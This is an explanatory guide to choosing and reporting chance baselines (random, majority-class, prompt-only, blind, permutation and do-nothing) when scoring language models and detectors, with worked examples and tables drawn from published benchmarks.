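# Choosing and reporting chance baselines when evaluating language models

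## What is a chance baseline, and when does it matter?

A chance baseline is the score that something without the ability being tested would get on a language model test. Researchers compare models by counting how many of the same questions each answers correctly, but that count is hard to interpret alone. On a true-or-false test, someone tossing a coin gets about half the questions right, and a program that always prints "true" does better than that if most of the statements are true. Researchers therefore compare a model's score with one or more chance baselines, and what they can conclude depends a good deal on which baselines they choose.

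Suppose a model gets 31 of 100 four-option questions right. Someone who picks at random gets 25 on average, so the model is six questions ahead, although about one guesser in ten would get 31 or more by luck. Now suppose C is the right answer to 33 of the questions, because the test's writer tended to put the right answer there. A program that always prints "C" then beats the model. Or suppose the wrong options sound slightly off, and a program given only the four options, without the question, gets 38. In that case 31 is a poor score for a model that was also given the question.

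Real tests can look much like this. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's judicial qualification commission publishes for appeal court candidates and measured how well one can score without reading the question.

| Way of answering | Share right |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 25.0% |
| Shortest option | 25.3% |
| Longest option | 27.8% |
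| Always "A" | 28.9% |
| Option with the most words | 30.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, options without the question | 38.3% |

A model that scored 31% on this exam would be six points above guessing but less than one point above a program that counts words. A preference for wordy options could explain most of the six points, but luck could not, since over nearly 12,000 questions a guesser would rarely score even one point above or below 25%.

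### How an evaluation arrives at a score

An item is one question, task or example in a test set. Each item has a label, which is the answer the test's makers consider correct, and the labels together form the answer key. The evaluator puts the item into a prompt, the model writes a response, and a program looks for the answer in the response and compares it with the label. The item scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores. If the program fails to find the answer, the item usually scores 0, even if the model answered correctly.

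A detector gives each item a number, which should be high for, say, lies and low for honest statements. The items it looks for are called positives, and the rest are negatives. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because positives may be rare. If 5 of 100 statements are lies, a detector that labels every statement honest is 95% accurate but finds no lies. Researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive a higher number than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. Five lies and 95 honest statements make 475 pairs. If the lie has the higher number in 380 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.80. A detector that gives every statement the same number ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the value for a detector that carries no information.

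An AUROC below 0.5 means that a classifier tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) is about identifying which of two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives, produced a response. For comparison, the author showed language models both prompts and a response and asked them to choose. Some of these classifiers scored well below 0.5. Reversing their rankings would have made them look informative, but the author reported the scores unchanged because deciding whether to reverse a ranking requires labelled examples.

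### An evaluation as an experiment

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose items represent a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that population. The test-set score estimates this average, with an error that shrinks as the number of items grows. Miller also remarks that a score seldom means much by itself and makes sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. A chance baseline provides another comparison, with the advantage that we know it reflects no ability to answer the questions.

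The null hypothesis, the assumption that the researcher tests against the data, is that the model does no better than the baseline. If a score as high as the observed one would be very unusual under that assumption, the researcher rejects it. Failing to reject it does not prove that the model is no better than the baseline, because a short test can miss a real ability.

Each baseline corresponds to a different null hypothesis, and rejecting one does not reject the others. When Ovcharov gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B the options of the Ukrainian exam without the questions, it got 29.2% right. Over thousands of items, that is too far above 25% to be explained by random guessing. But Llama answered "A" to 92% of the items, a habit that alone would score about 28.7%. The result is consistent with nearly always answering "A", so it doesn't show that the model can recognise sound legal statements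 from the options alone.

### The baselines and the explanations they test

Luck is the simplest alternative explanation for a good score. To check for it, researchers compare the score with the random baseline, which is the expected score from picking answers at random (25% when every item has four options). Yauney and Mimno (2024) point out in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that researchers treat this baseline as a single number, although individual random guessers' scores vary around it, especially on a small test.

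Evaluators also often try several wordings of a prompt and publish the best result, which makes a high score by luck more likely. For this case, Yauney and Mimno propose the maximum random baseline, which is the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were attempts. With 100 four-option items and ten attempts, it is about 32%, so a model whose best attempt gets 31 items right falls slightly below it.

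One baseline for a skewed answer key is the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common correct label, such as "A" on the Ukrainian exam. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), which tests whether audio models can detect emotion in speech, reports this baseline beside the random one. It also reports the expected score of a guesser that names each emotion as often as the tested model does, which accounts for how often the model gives each label as well as how often each label is correct.

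The constant-policy baseline applies the same idea to behaviour instead of labels. It is the score for doing the same thing on every item, such as always refusing, always abstaining or taking no action. If a safety test has 80 harmful requests that should be refused and 20 harmless ones that should be answered, a program that refuses everything scores 80%. A model that scores 82% may therefore have very little ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

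Clues in the text are harder to rule out, because no formula gives their size and measuring them requires building and running a predictor. A prompt-only baseline is the score of a predictor that sees only the prompt, or part of it, and lacks the information or access that the claim is about. On multiple-choice tests, the predictor usually sees the answer options without the question. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021), for example, a model chooses the answer it rates most probable with the question left out. On a sound test, this score should be close to the random baseline, but often it isn't. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options from three sets of questions, and the models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 percentage points. A high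 prompt-only baseline means one can't argue that a model given the full question must have used it, though it doesn't prove that the model relied on the same clues.

For detectors, the equivalent is a blind baseline, which reads the text but never uses the model under examination. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, applied it to membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. Without access to the model, a detector should get an AUROC of 0.5. On one collection of book excerpts, a classifier that looked only at which words occurred reached 0.914, while the best published method reached 0.880. Blind detectors beat the published methods on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined. Success on those datasets is therefore not evidence that a method has extracted any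 information from the model.

The last rival explanation, a badly run comparison model, arises when someone claims that extra training or a new method has improved a model. The untreated-model baseline is the score of the same model without the addition, properly prompted and scored. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards answers that a program can check. The training also appeared to improve scores on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. But the trained models more often wrote their answers in a box, where the public scoring programs look first, while the original models mostly stated theirs in a sentence. When Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that reads both forms, 82% of the apparent gain disappeared.

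These models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lyu found almost no gain of this kind in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, so the fault needs to be checked for rather than assumed. The fault can be large enough to reverse a result. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) found published cases where the trained model scored below the model it started from, once the starting model was given suitable prompts and settings.

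Terms for baselines are not standardized, and "prompt-only" is the most likely to mislead. *MathShikkha* (2026), on mathematics in Bangla, uses "prompting-only baselines" for models that receive the whole problem but have had no further training. One of these models scores 37.11% before that training and 47.42% after it. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) uses "prompt-only" for a model that works from a written instruction without labelled examples. Both baselines are capable models with everything they need to answer, so comparisons with them measure what training adds but cannot test for luck or for clues in the text. Calling them untreated-model baselines distinguishes them from predictors that lack part of the input.

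### Where the question arises in late 2026

Guessing no longer plausibly explains the leading models' scores on most ordinary tests. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page ranks models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The best score on September 1, 2026 was 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on it because the test no longer distinguishes them. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, all familiar benchmarks a year or two ago. Scores on newer, harder tests are also approaching the maximum. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

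Clues in the text can still matter at that level. After Ovcharov removed the exam items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer without the question, the stronger GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly with the question hidden. Most other models in that study gained little from such clues. Part of a high score on a multiple-choice test may therefore come from the options, and the amount varies by model.

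Luck or simple habits could still explain the scores of small and older models. The lowest scorers in the Vals AI table are Command R+ with 31.06%, GPT-3.5 with 30.56% and Laguna M.1 with 27.02%, which almost exactly matches the invented example. Developers are also still working on small models because they are cheap and fast. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) describes a system that answers medical exam questions by comparing numerical summaries of the question and of each option. Its first versions got about 33% right. Guessing gives 25.04%, slightly above 25% because a few questions have three options. A rule that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data gives 28.09%. The first versions therefore beat guessing by about eight points and this rule by about five.

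Mantha also paired each question with the options of a different question, and accuracy returned to chance, as it should if the system reads the question. This check takes little effort and is worth copying. Later versions of the system reached between 41.7% and 46.0%, where the choice between the two baselines matters much less.

Some evaluators build the correction for guessing into the score. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), which covers models that have not yet learned to follow instructions, considers rescaling each task's scores so that the random baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. Artificial Analysis runs an index for "decision models", which choose among fixed options in one step without writing text. To measure whether a decision holds when the question is reworded, the index counts only the probability a model puts on an option above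 what an even split would give it.

Small specialised tests are a problem for models of any size because luck affects scores more when there are few items. Yauney and Mimno ran six small models on 16 tasks with between 32 and 200 items each, trying up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt and keeping the best. Of 255 results above the random baseline, 56 fell short of the maximum random baseline. The models are now out of date, but the maximum random baseline is calculated the same way for newer ones because it depends only on the number of items, options and attempts.

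Safety measurements often combine these difficulties. The behaviour may be rare, the scenarios take work to write, and the test may have only two possible outcomes, so a guesser would get half the answers right. Detectors add another difficulty, because a better model does not lower the blind baseline, which depends on the texts the researchers collected. If the positives come from before a certain date and the negatives from after it, a program that looks for dates can separate them.

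## What would a guesser score?

The random baseline is the easiest chance baseline to calculate because it depends only on the test's format and scoring rule. If an item has k options and one correct answer, someone who picks uniformly at random is right with probability 1/k, so the expected accuracy over a set of such items is also 1/k. This holds even when the answer key is skewed: if every answer on a four-option test is "C", a random guesser still gets a quarter of the items right on average.

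The same reasoning works for scores other than right and wrong. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), every option has a numerical value, and a guesser's expected score is the average value of an item's options, averaged over the items. If one option is worth 1 and the others 0, this gives 1/k again.

When items have different numbers of options, the baseline is the average of 1/k over the items, where k is the number of options for each item. If a test has 50 items with two options and 50 with five, the baseline is (50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.2)/100, or 35%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, 3.5, gives 28.6%, which is too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) averages 1/k over its multiple-choice questions and gets 28%. A small Llama model scored 31% on them, three points above that baseline. Assuming four options for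 every question would lower the baseline to 25% and make the margin six points.

The baseline also depends on how the scoring program handles unclear answers. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on which 83% of the questions have ten options and the rest have fewer, so guessing gives about 11%. When the scoring program found no answer in a response, it substituted a random option. A model that wrote only gibberish would therefore also get about 11%, whereas a program that marked missing answers wrong would give it 0. Mantha similarly divides the credit equally among options tied for the highest rating, and the system earns the correct option's share. A system that rates all options the same therefore scores exactly the random baseline.

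### Several correct options

Some questions have more than one correct option, and the model gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set. A guesser then has to decide how many options to tick, so there is no single random baseline. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) includes 588 questions about cyber threats with six options each. It puts the baseline between 1.74%, for a guesser who first picks at random how many options to tick, from one to six, and 2.9%, for one who always ticks two.

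A simpler guesser, who always ticks one option at random, does better than either. By the paper's counts, 201 of the 588 questions have just one correct option, so this guesser gets 201/588 × 1/6, or 5.7%. The first row and the last two rows below follow from the same counts.

| How the guesser ticks options | Expected exact matches |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each option | 1.6% |
| Picks a number from one to six, then that many options | 1.7% |
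| Always ticks two | 2.9% |
| Always ticks one | 5.7% |
| Knows how many are correct and ticks that many | 10.4% |

The guesser should know as much about the format as the model does. The baseline is 10.4% if the prompt states how many options to choose and 5.7% if it doesn't. In *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026), a guesser who knows the number of correct options scores 4.47% on 531 questions about video recordings.

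### Joined items and repeated attempts

Test makers can lower the baseline by scoring items together. For example, they can pair a true statement with a false version of it and give credit only if the model judges both correctly. Someone who tosses a coin for each statement succeeds 25% of the time. But if the prompt shows the two statements side by side and indicates that exactly one is true, a single coin toss answers both, and the baseline is still 50%.

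Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, used a set of visual tests from psychology. They turned each question with five options into five yes-or-no questions, and the model has to get all five right. Guessing then succeeds one time in 32, or 3.13%, instead of 20%. Across all 20 tests, the chance baseline fell from 22.47% to 2.89%.

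A score that requires all five answers to be right can't be read like ordinary accuracy. On a test of recognising identical pictures, most models scored between 30% and 60%. Yuan and colleagues see these middling scores as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning, because people either do the task almost perfectly or fail it entirely. However, a model that answers each yes-or-no question correctly 87% of the time gets all five right in about half of the cases, if its errors are independent. The scoring rule may therefore explain much of why the scores are middling.

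Repeated attempts at the same item raise the baseline if one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a four-option item, this gives 25% with one attempt, 68% with four and 94% with ten. A guesser who never repeats an answer is certain to succeed by the fourth attempt.

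If all k attempts must succeed, the baseline is p^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) considers asking a five-option question ten times. A random guesser has about a one in ten million chance of getting all ten right. This requirement lowers the score of a model that guesses afresh each time, but a model that always answers "A" still gets ten out of ten on every question whose answer is "A".

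Questions with short numeric answers have no list of options, so the baseline depends on which answers are common. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If all of them were equally likely, one guess would be right 0.1% of the time, and 100 independent guesses would include the right answer 9.5% of the time. A guesser who knows which answers come up most often can do better, especially with many attempts.

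For numeric questions, *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) uses a different guesser, which always gives the average of the correct answers on the topic. If those answers are 6, 12 and 15, the guess is always 11. This is sensible if the scorer accepts near misses. If only exact answers count, 11 is never right, while always answering 12 gets one question in three.

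### How the metric changes the baseline

The same guesses can have very different expected scores under different metrics. If a question has six options, two of them correct, a guesser who ticks two at random has a 1/15 (6.7%) chance of an exact match. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) lists three common metrics that give partial credit. Precision is the share of the ticked options that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct options that are ticked. Both average 33.3% for this guesser. The Jaccard index is the number of options that are both ticked and correct, divided by the number that are ticked, correct or both. It averages 24.4%. A guesser who ticks all six options gets no exact matches, but has a recall of 100% and a Jaccard index of 33.3%.

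A higher baseline doesn't necessarily change which model scores highest. In *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?*, switching from exact matches to the Jaccard index raised scores by a median of 18.3 points on questions that span several videos, but hardly changed the order of the models. However, comparing the new scores with the old baseline of 4.47% would make all the models look much better than they are.

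For detectors, the baseline often depends on prevalence, the share q of cases that are positive. AUROC is an exception, since it is 0.5 for an uninformative detector at any prevalence. To calculate average precision, one goes down the detector's ranking, notes at each positive what share of the cases so far are positive, and averages these shares. In a random ranking that share is about q everywhere, so the baseline is q.

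F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). A detector that calls every case positive has a recall of 1 and a precision of q, the share of cases that are positive, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q). A detector that flags half of the cases at random has the same precision but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is lower.

| Metric and detector | 5% positive | 50% positive | 80% positive |
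|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, uninformative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average precision, random ranking | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1, flags half at random | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| F1, flags everything | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

An F1 of 0.65 on a balanced test is below the 0.67 one gets by flagging everything, though it may look like modest success. An average precision of 0.30 is six times the baseline if only 5% of cases are positive.

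If the formula is hard to work out, one can simulate the guesser. *CGBench* (2025), a test on clinical genetics research, has a task in which the model picks five codes that fit the evidence. For each example, the researchers made 100 random draws of five codes, scored each draw for precision and recall, and averaged the results. For a task with only two possible answers, they used the formula, which gives 50%.

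### Moving chance to zero

A score of 40% is below chance on a test with two options per question and well above chance on a test with ten. The chance-corrected score makes such results easier to compare. It is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the score and c is the baseline, so it is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect result. A model that gets 31% on a four-option test has a chance-corrected score of (0.31 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.08.

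Some exams have long made the same correction by taking off 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer to a question with k options. On 100 four-option questions, a candidate with 31 right and 69 wrong gets 31 − 69/3 = 8 marks, the same 8% as before. These exams usually give 0 for a blank, so candidates who don't know an answer lose nothing by leaving it blank, whereas the formula for s treats a missing answer as wrong.

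*MuseBench* (2026), on understanding audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies. This can give a different result from correcting the total score. Suppose a test has 50 two-option and 50 five-option items. One model gets 90% of the two-option items and 30% of the five-option items right, and a second gets 60% of both. Both models score 60% overall, which corrects to 0.38. Corrected item by item, the first model gets 0.46 and the second 0.35, because this method deducts a whole mark for a wrong answer on a two-option item but only a quarter of a mark on a five-option item.

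Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters, has the same form. Here s is how often the raters agree, and c is how often they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. When the rater is a model, the second rater is the answer key. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and kappa for a palindrome-recognition task with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. An accuracy of 0.919 corresponds to a kappa of 0.838, which equals (0.919 − 0.5)/0.5.

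The two measures agree there because the answer key is balanced. If 80% of the correct answers were "yes", a model that always answers "yes" would have an accuracy of 80%, or 0.6 after correcting for a coin toss. Its kappa would be 0, because the agreement expected by chance between its answers and this key is also 80%.

Correcting for chance can also affect comparisons between parts of a test. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) compares how well models know regional words from different countries. With the ordinary Jaccard index, the scores partly tracked the chance baseline. Switching to an adjusted index reduced the number of significant correlations with the baseline across ten models from eight to three, and changed how the differences between countries should be interpreted. Even with the adjusted index, the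 chance baseline was 0.137 rather than zero.

### Averages over several tests

Rescaling scores on one test by a single baseline never changes the order of the models on that test. Rescaling several tests can change the models' order in the average, because it stretches scores on some tests more than others. Correction turns a one-point difference on a two-option test into two points but leaves a one-point difference on a free-response test unchanged.

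Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranked models on six tests in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, whose retirement burtenshaw announced in March 2025. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why it rescaled each test's scores before averaging them. By raw scores, the two hardest tests appeared to be a set of competition mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro. After rescaling, the two hardest were the mathematics problems and GPQA, a four-option science test on which most models at the time barely beat guessing.

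The post also describes two invented models, A and B in the table below. A has the higher raw average, but its 52% on the two-option test is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the post concludes that B should rank first. C and D are another invented pair.

| Model | Free answers | Two options | Raw average | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25 | −5, or 5 if scores below chance count as 0 |
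| C | 30 | 60 | 45 | 25 |
| D | 22 | 66 | 44 | 27 |

B overtakes A only if scores below chance are set to zero. The leaderboard did this, as its staff explained in reply to Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results*. C and D change places even without this step, because the formula doubles D's lead on the two-option test.

Setting negative scores to zero raises the average score for guessing above 0, because negative scores no longer offset the positive ones. On a two-option test with 100 items, guessers would average about 4 points out of 100.

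The leaderboard's baselines were also approximate. It used 10% for MMLU-Pro, but ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine options. Staff agreed and called the 10% figure a practical simplification. The error is small, since a guesser would score about one point instead of zero. Similarly, recojt noted in *Normalization for MuSR object placement* that questions in one reasoning test have between two and five options. The leaderboard assumed five throughout, which sets the baseline too low.

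### Shuffling when there is no formula

For some measures, a guesser's score is hard to calculate directly. An evaluator can estimate it by shuffling the model's responses among the items and scoring the new pairs as usual. The average score over many shuffles is called a permutation baseline. On a multiple-choice test, this gives, on average, the same chance score c that Cohen's kappa uses, because shuffling preserves how often the model chooses each label but removes the connection between its answers and the questions.

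Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) needed a chance baseline for *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, which studies whether AI agents take the same steps when they get the same task in another language. They gave eight models tasks in 41 languages and recorded which tools each model called, and in what order. The only tools were search, calculate, translate, summarize and finish. The researchers did not run the tools, so the models chose their steps without seeing any outcomes.

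To compare two sequences, the researchers divided twice the number of matching steps by the total number of steps in both. If an agent handles one task with "translate, finish" and an unrelated one with "search, finish", the similarity is 0.5 because both include "finish". Two empty sequences count as identical. The model GPT-OSS-120B produced no readable sequence in 76% of its runs and still got the two highest uncorrected agreement scores in the study. The researchers therefore dropped every pair with an empty sequence.

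Models don't always repeat their own steps even in one language, so Mukherjee and colleagues ran each task twice and divided the agreement between languages by the agreement within a language, a ratio they call retention. With random sampling switched off, retention was 71–73% for the four large models in the main comparison, as though a model kept nearly three quarters of its way of working when the language changed.

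They then shuffled the sequences among the tasks within each language, keeping to sequences of similar length, and measured the agreement between languages again. They did this 200 times for each of 66 combinations of model, test and settings. Sequences for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56. The average ranged from 0.35 on the test with the longest sequences to 0.64 on a reading test.

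For the four large models, agreement averaged 0.837 within a language and 0.606 between languages, so retention, the ratio of the second to the first, was 72%. Subtracting a baseline of 0.561 from both leaves 0.276 and 0.045, which lowers retention to 16%. Mukherjee and colleagues corrected each combination separately and got 15–18%. The gap between the two agreement figures is 0.23 either way, so a claim about the gap is much safer than a claim about the ratio.

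The corrected 15–18% measures the part of the agreement that depends on the particular task. Shuffling treats any routine that a model uses for every task as chance agreement. If a model always translates first and then answers, in every language, that real consistency raises the baseline instead of the corrected score. The low corrected score therefore doesn't show that the models abandon five sixths of their behaviour when the language changes. It supports the claim that models adapt their steps to the task differently in different languages. The uncorrected 71–73% also includes agreement that comes from general habits.

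The correction also weakens the finding that the four models are nearly alike. They still lie within three percentage points of each other, but that difference is proportionally much larger at 15% than at 71%. The correction also reversed the order of two smaller models. Qwen3-8B's retention fell from 73.5% to 10.9%, and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 65.4% to 15.5%. Qwen3-8B used very short sequences, about two steps on average, which tend to match regardless of the task.

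When the baseline is close to 1, a small error in it can change the corrected score a lot. On the reading test, Qwen3-8B's permutation baseline was 0.947 and its agreement between languages was 0.950. The correction divides the difference by 1 − 0.947, so raising the baseline by only 0.005 would move the corrected agreement from 0.046 to −0.055. Mukherjee and colleagues draw no conclusion from that result alone, and base the reversal on averages over all six tests.

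## When is a fixed answer, or doing nothing, harder to beat than guessing?

Guessing uniformly at random gets the same average score however skewed the answer key is, but a fixed answer can score much higher. Suppose a yes-no test has 100 questions, and the answer to 70 of them is "yes". Tossing a coin for each question scores 50% on average. Saying "yes" to a random 70% of the questions, to match the skew, scores 58% on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always saying "yes" scores 70%.

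When some labels are more common than others, guessing in proportion to their shares has a lower expected score than always giving the most common label (the majority-class baseline). If 70% of the correct answers are "yes" and 30% are "no", a guesser who says "yes" with probability p, whatever the question, has an expected score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. With more than two labels, the expected score is an average of the labels' shares, weighted by how often the guesser uses each label, so it can't exceed the largest share. No way of answering that ignores the questions therefore has a higher expected score than the majority-class baseline.

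BoolQ, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2019, consists of yes-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. About 62% of the answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" scores about 62%, while tossing a coin scores 50% on average and guessing "yes" 62% of the time scores 53%. A model that scores 65% is 15 points above a coin toss but only three points above always answering "yes".

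### Where the majority label should come from

The easiest way to find the majority label, counting the labels in the test itself, gives the baseline information that a model doesn't have and makes the baseline too high on a small test. If someone draws 20 questions from a large pool with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, one answer will usually be more common by luck. On average, that answer will be correct for about 59% of the questions, compared with 50% for an answer chosen before seeing the key. With 100 four-option questions and randomly placed answers, the most common letter will be correct for about 30 on average, compared with 25 for a letter chosen in advance.

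It is better to pick the most common label in the training or development data and then score that label on the test. Mantha's 28.09% baseline for medical exam questions used training data in this way. If no such data exist, the evaluator can still report the most common label's share of the test, which is the highest score any fixed answer could get. Predicting each item's label from the majority of the other test items instead can fail badly. If a test has 50 "yes" and 50 "no" answers, leaving out a "yes" item leaves 49 "yes" and 50 "no", so the rule predicts "no". The reverse happens for each "no" item, so the rule scores 0%.

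### When balanced accuracy is the better remedy

An evaluator can switch to balanced accuracy instead of raising the baseline. This score is the share of correct answers for each label, averaged over the labels. A program that always says "yes" gets 100% of the "yes" questions right and none of the "no" questions, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. With k labels, any way of answering that ignores the questions has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/k.

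The table compares three invented models on the 70/30 test.

| Answers | "Yes" questions right (of 70) | "No" questions right (of 30) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Model A | 68 | 4 | 72% | 55% |
| Model B | 56 | 16 | 72% | 67% |
| Model C | 46 | 20 | 66% | 66% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but A answers "yes" to almost every question. Model C scores below the majority-class baseline, although it clearly distinguishes the two kinds of question, answering "yes" to two thirds of the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and to one third of the others. Failing to beat the majority-class baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

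Balanced accuracy is the better choice when the test's mix of labels is arbitrary, or when comparing tests with different mixes. Plain accuracy, reported beside the majority-class baseline, is better when the test has the same mix as the intended use and all errors are equally serious. In that case, C is less useful than a program that always says "yes". Balanced accuracy is also noisier when one label is rare. If a test has only five "no" questions, each of them moves the score by 10 points.

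### The position of the answer

On a multiple-choice test, the letter of the correct option is a label too. If a model ignores the content and chooses some letters more often than others, its expected score is the sum, over all letters, of the share of correct answers at that letter times the share of the model's choices that go to it. When the correct answers are spread evenly over k letters, this sum is 1/k however the model's choices are distributed, so favoring certain letters can change the expected score only if the answer key is uneven.

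Answer keys are often uneven when a language model writes the questions. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C around 80% of the time. If B and C were each correct 40% of the time and A and D 10% each, a program that always answers "B" would score 40%, and one that always answers "A" would score 10%. A model that ignores the content and chooses B 60% of the time, C 20%, and A and D 10% each would score 34%, which looks like modest ability.

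*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) compares where several models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Asking the models to write options without letters didn't remove the bias, since they then put the correct answer first more often.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, is an extreme case because its stored multiple-choice data always list the correct answer first. In Hugging Face's copy, for example, the labels for a question about the world's smallest country are 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 marks the correct answer. If an evaluator shows the options in this order, a program that always answers "A" scores 100%, while random guessing gets about a fifth of the questions right.

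The order of the answers was not a problem at first. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, explains that the original method compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer, so the model never saw a list. Later evaluators began showing all the options at once and asking for a letter. The creators now recommend a version with two options, mainly because of clues in the wording of the wrong answers, but evaluators need to shuffle those two options as well.

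It is not always obvious whether a tool shuffles the answer options. In Inspect Evals' *TruthfulQA*, the documentation for one public tool, the sample prompt lists the correct answer first. The tool's "shuffle" setting is on by default, but according to the documentation it shuffles the dataset, which may mean only the order of the questions. Another tool does shuffle the answer choices, according to EvalScope's *truthful qa* page. A TruthfulQA score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which order the model saw.

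The size of the effect varies a lot between tests. *SATA-BENCH* normally shows its options in a fixed order. When the researchers shuffled them, all three models tested got worse, and Claude 3 Haiku lost 24 points of exact-match accuracy. In *ABCD* (2026), many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order. The researchers think this is because the models rely on position, though memorising the questions during training might produce the same pattern.

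*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), by contrast, reports that shuffling the options in six sets of medical questions changed the average accuracy of two models by less than one point, from 66.70% to 67.02% and from 47.11% to 47.75%. The models could still have had favourite letters, because favouring a letter doesn't raise accuracy on average if the correct answers are already spread evenly across the letters.

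A preference for one answer letter can also lower a capable model's score. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system for scientific papers that chose the last option about twice as often as expected by chance. The researchers asked each question three times with the options in different places and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, though only four answers changed. They found the problem by counting how often the system chose each letter, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The same count is useful when testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, because a letter preference can distort those tests too.

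Shuffling the options once returns the expected score of any strategy based only on letters to 1/k, but the new answer key may still be somewhat uneven by chance. Rotating the correct answer through every position removes that unevenness. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* asked every question four times, with the correct answer once at each letter. A program that always gives the same letter is then right exactly one time in four, but this method requires four times as many runs.

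### Agents that do nothing

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching a database or changing a booking. It can take so many actions that random ones almost never complete a task. A random baseline is therefore close to zero and not very informative, while doing nothing can score much higher.

τ-bench tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, can read and change a database, and has to follow the company's written policy. Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based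 on GPT-4o, a capable model when the benchmark came out, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

This result follows from the scoring rule, which compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced and, for some tasks, also checks that the agent's replies contain required text. If the correct outcome is a refusal, the database should stay unchanged, and often no text is required. An agent that never looked up the ticket then passes, as does one that checked the policy and declined.

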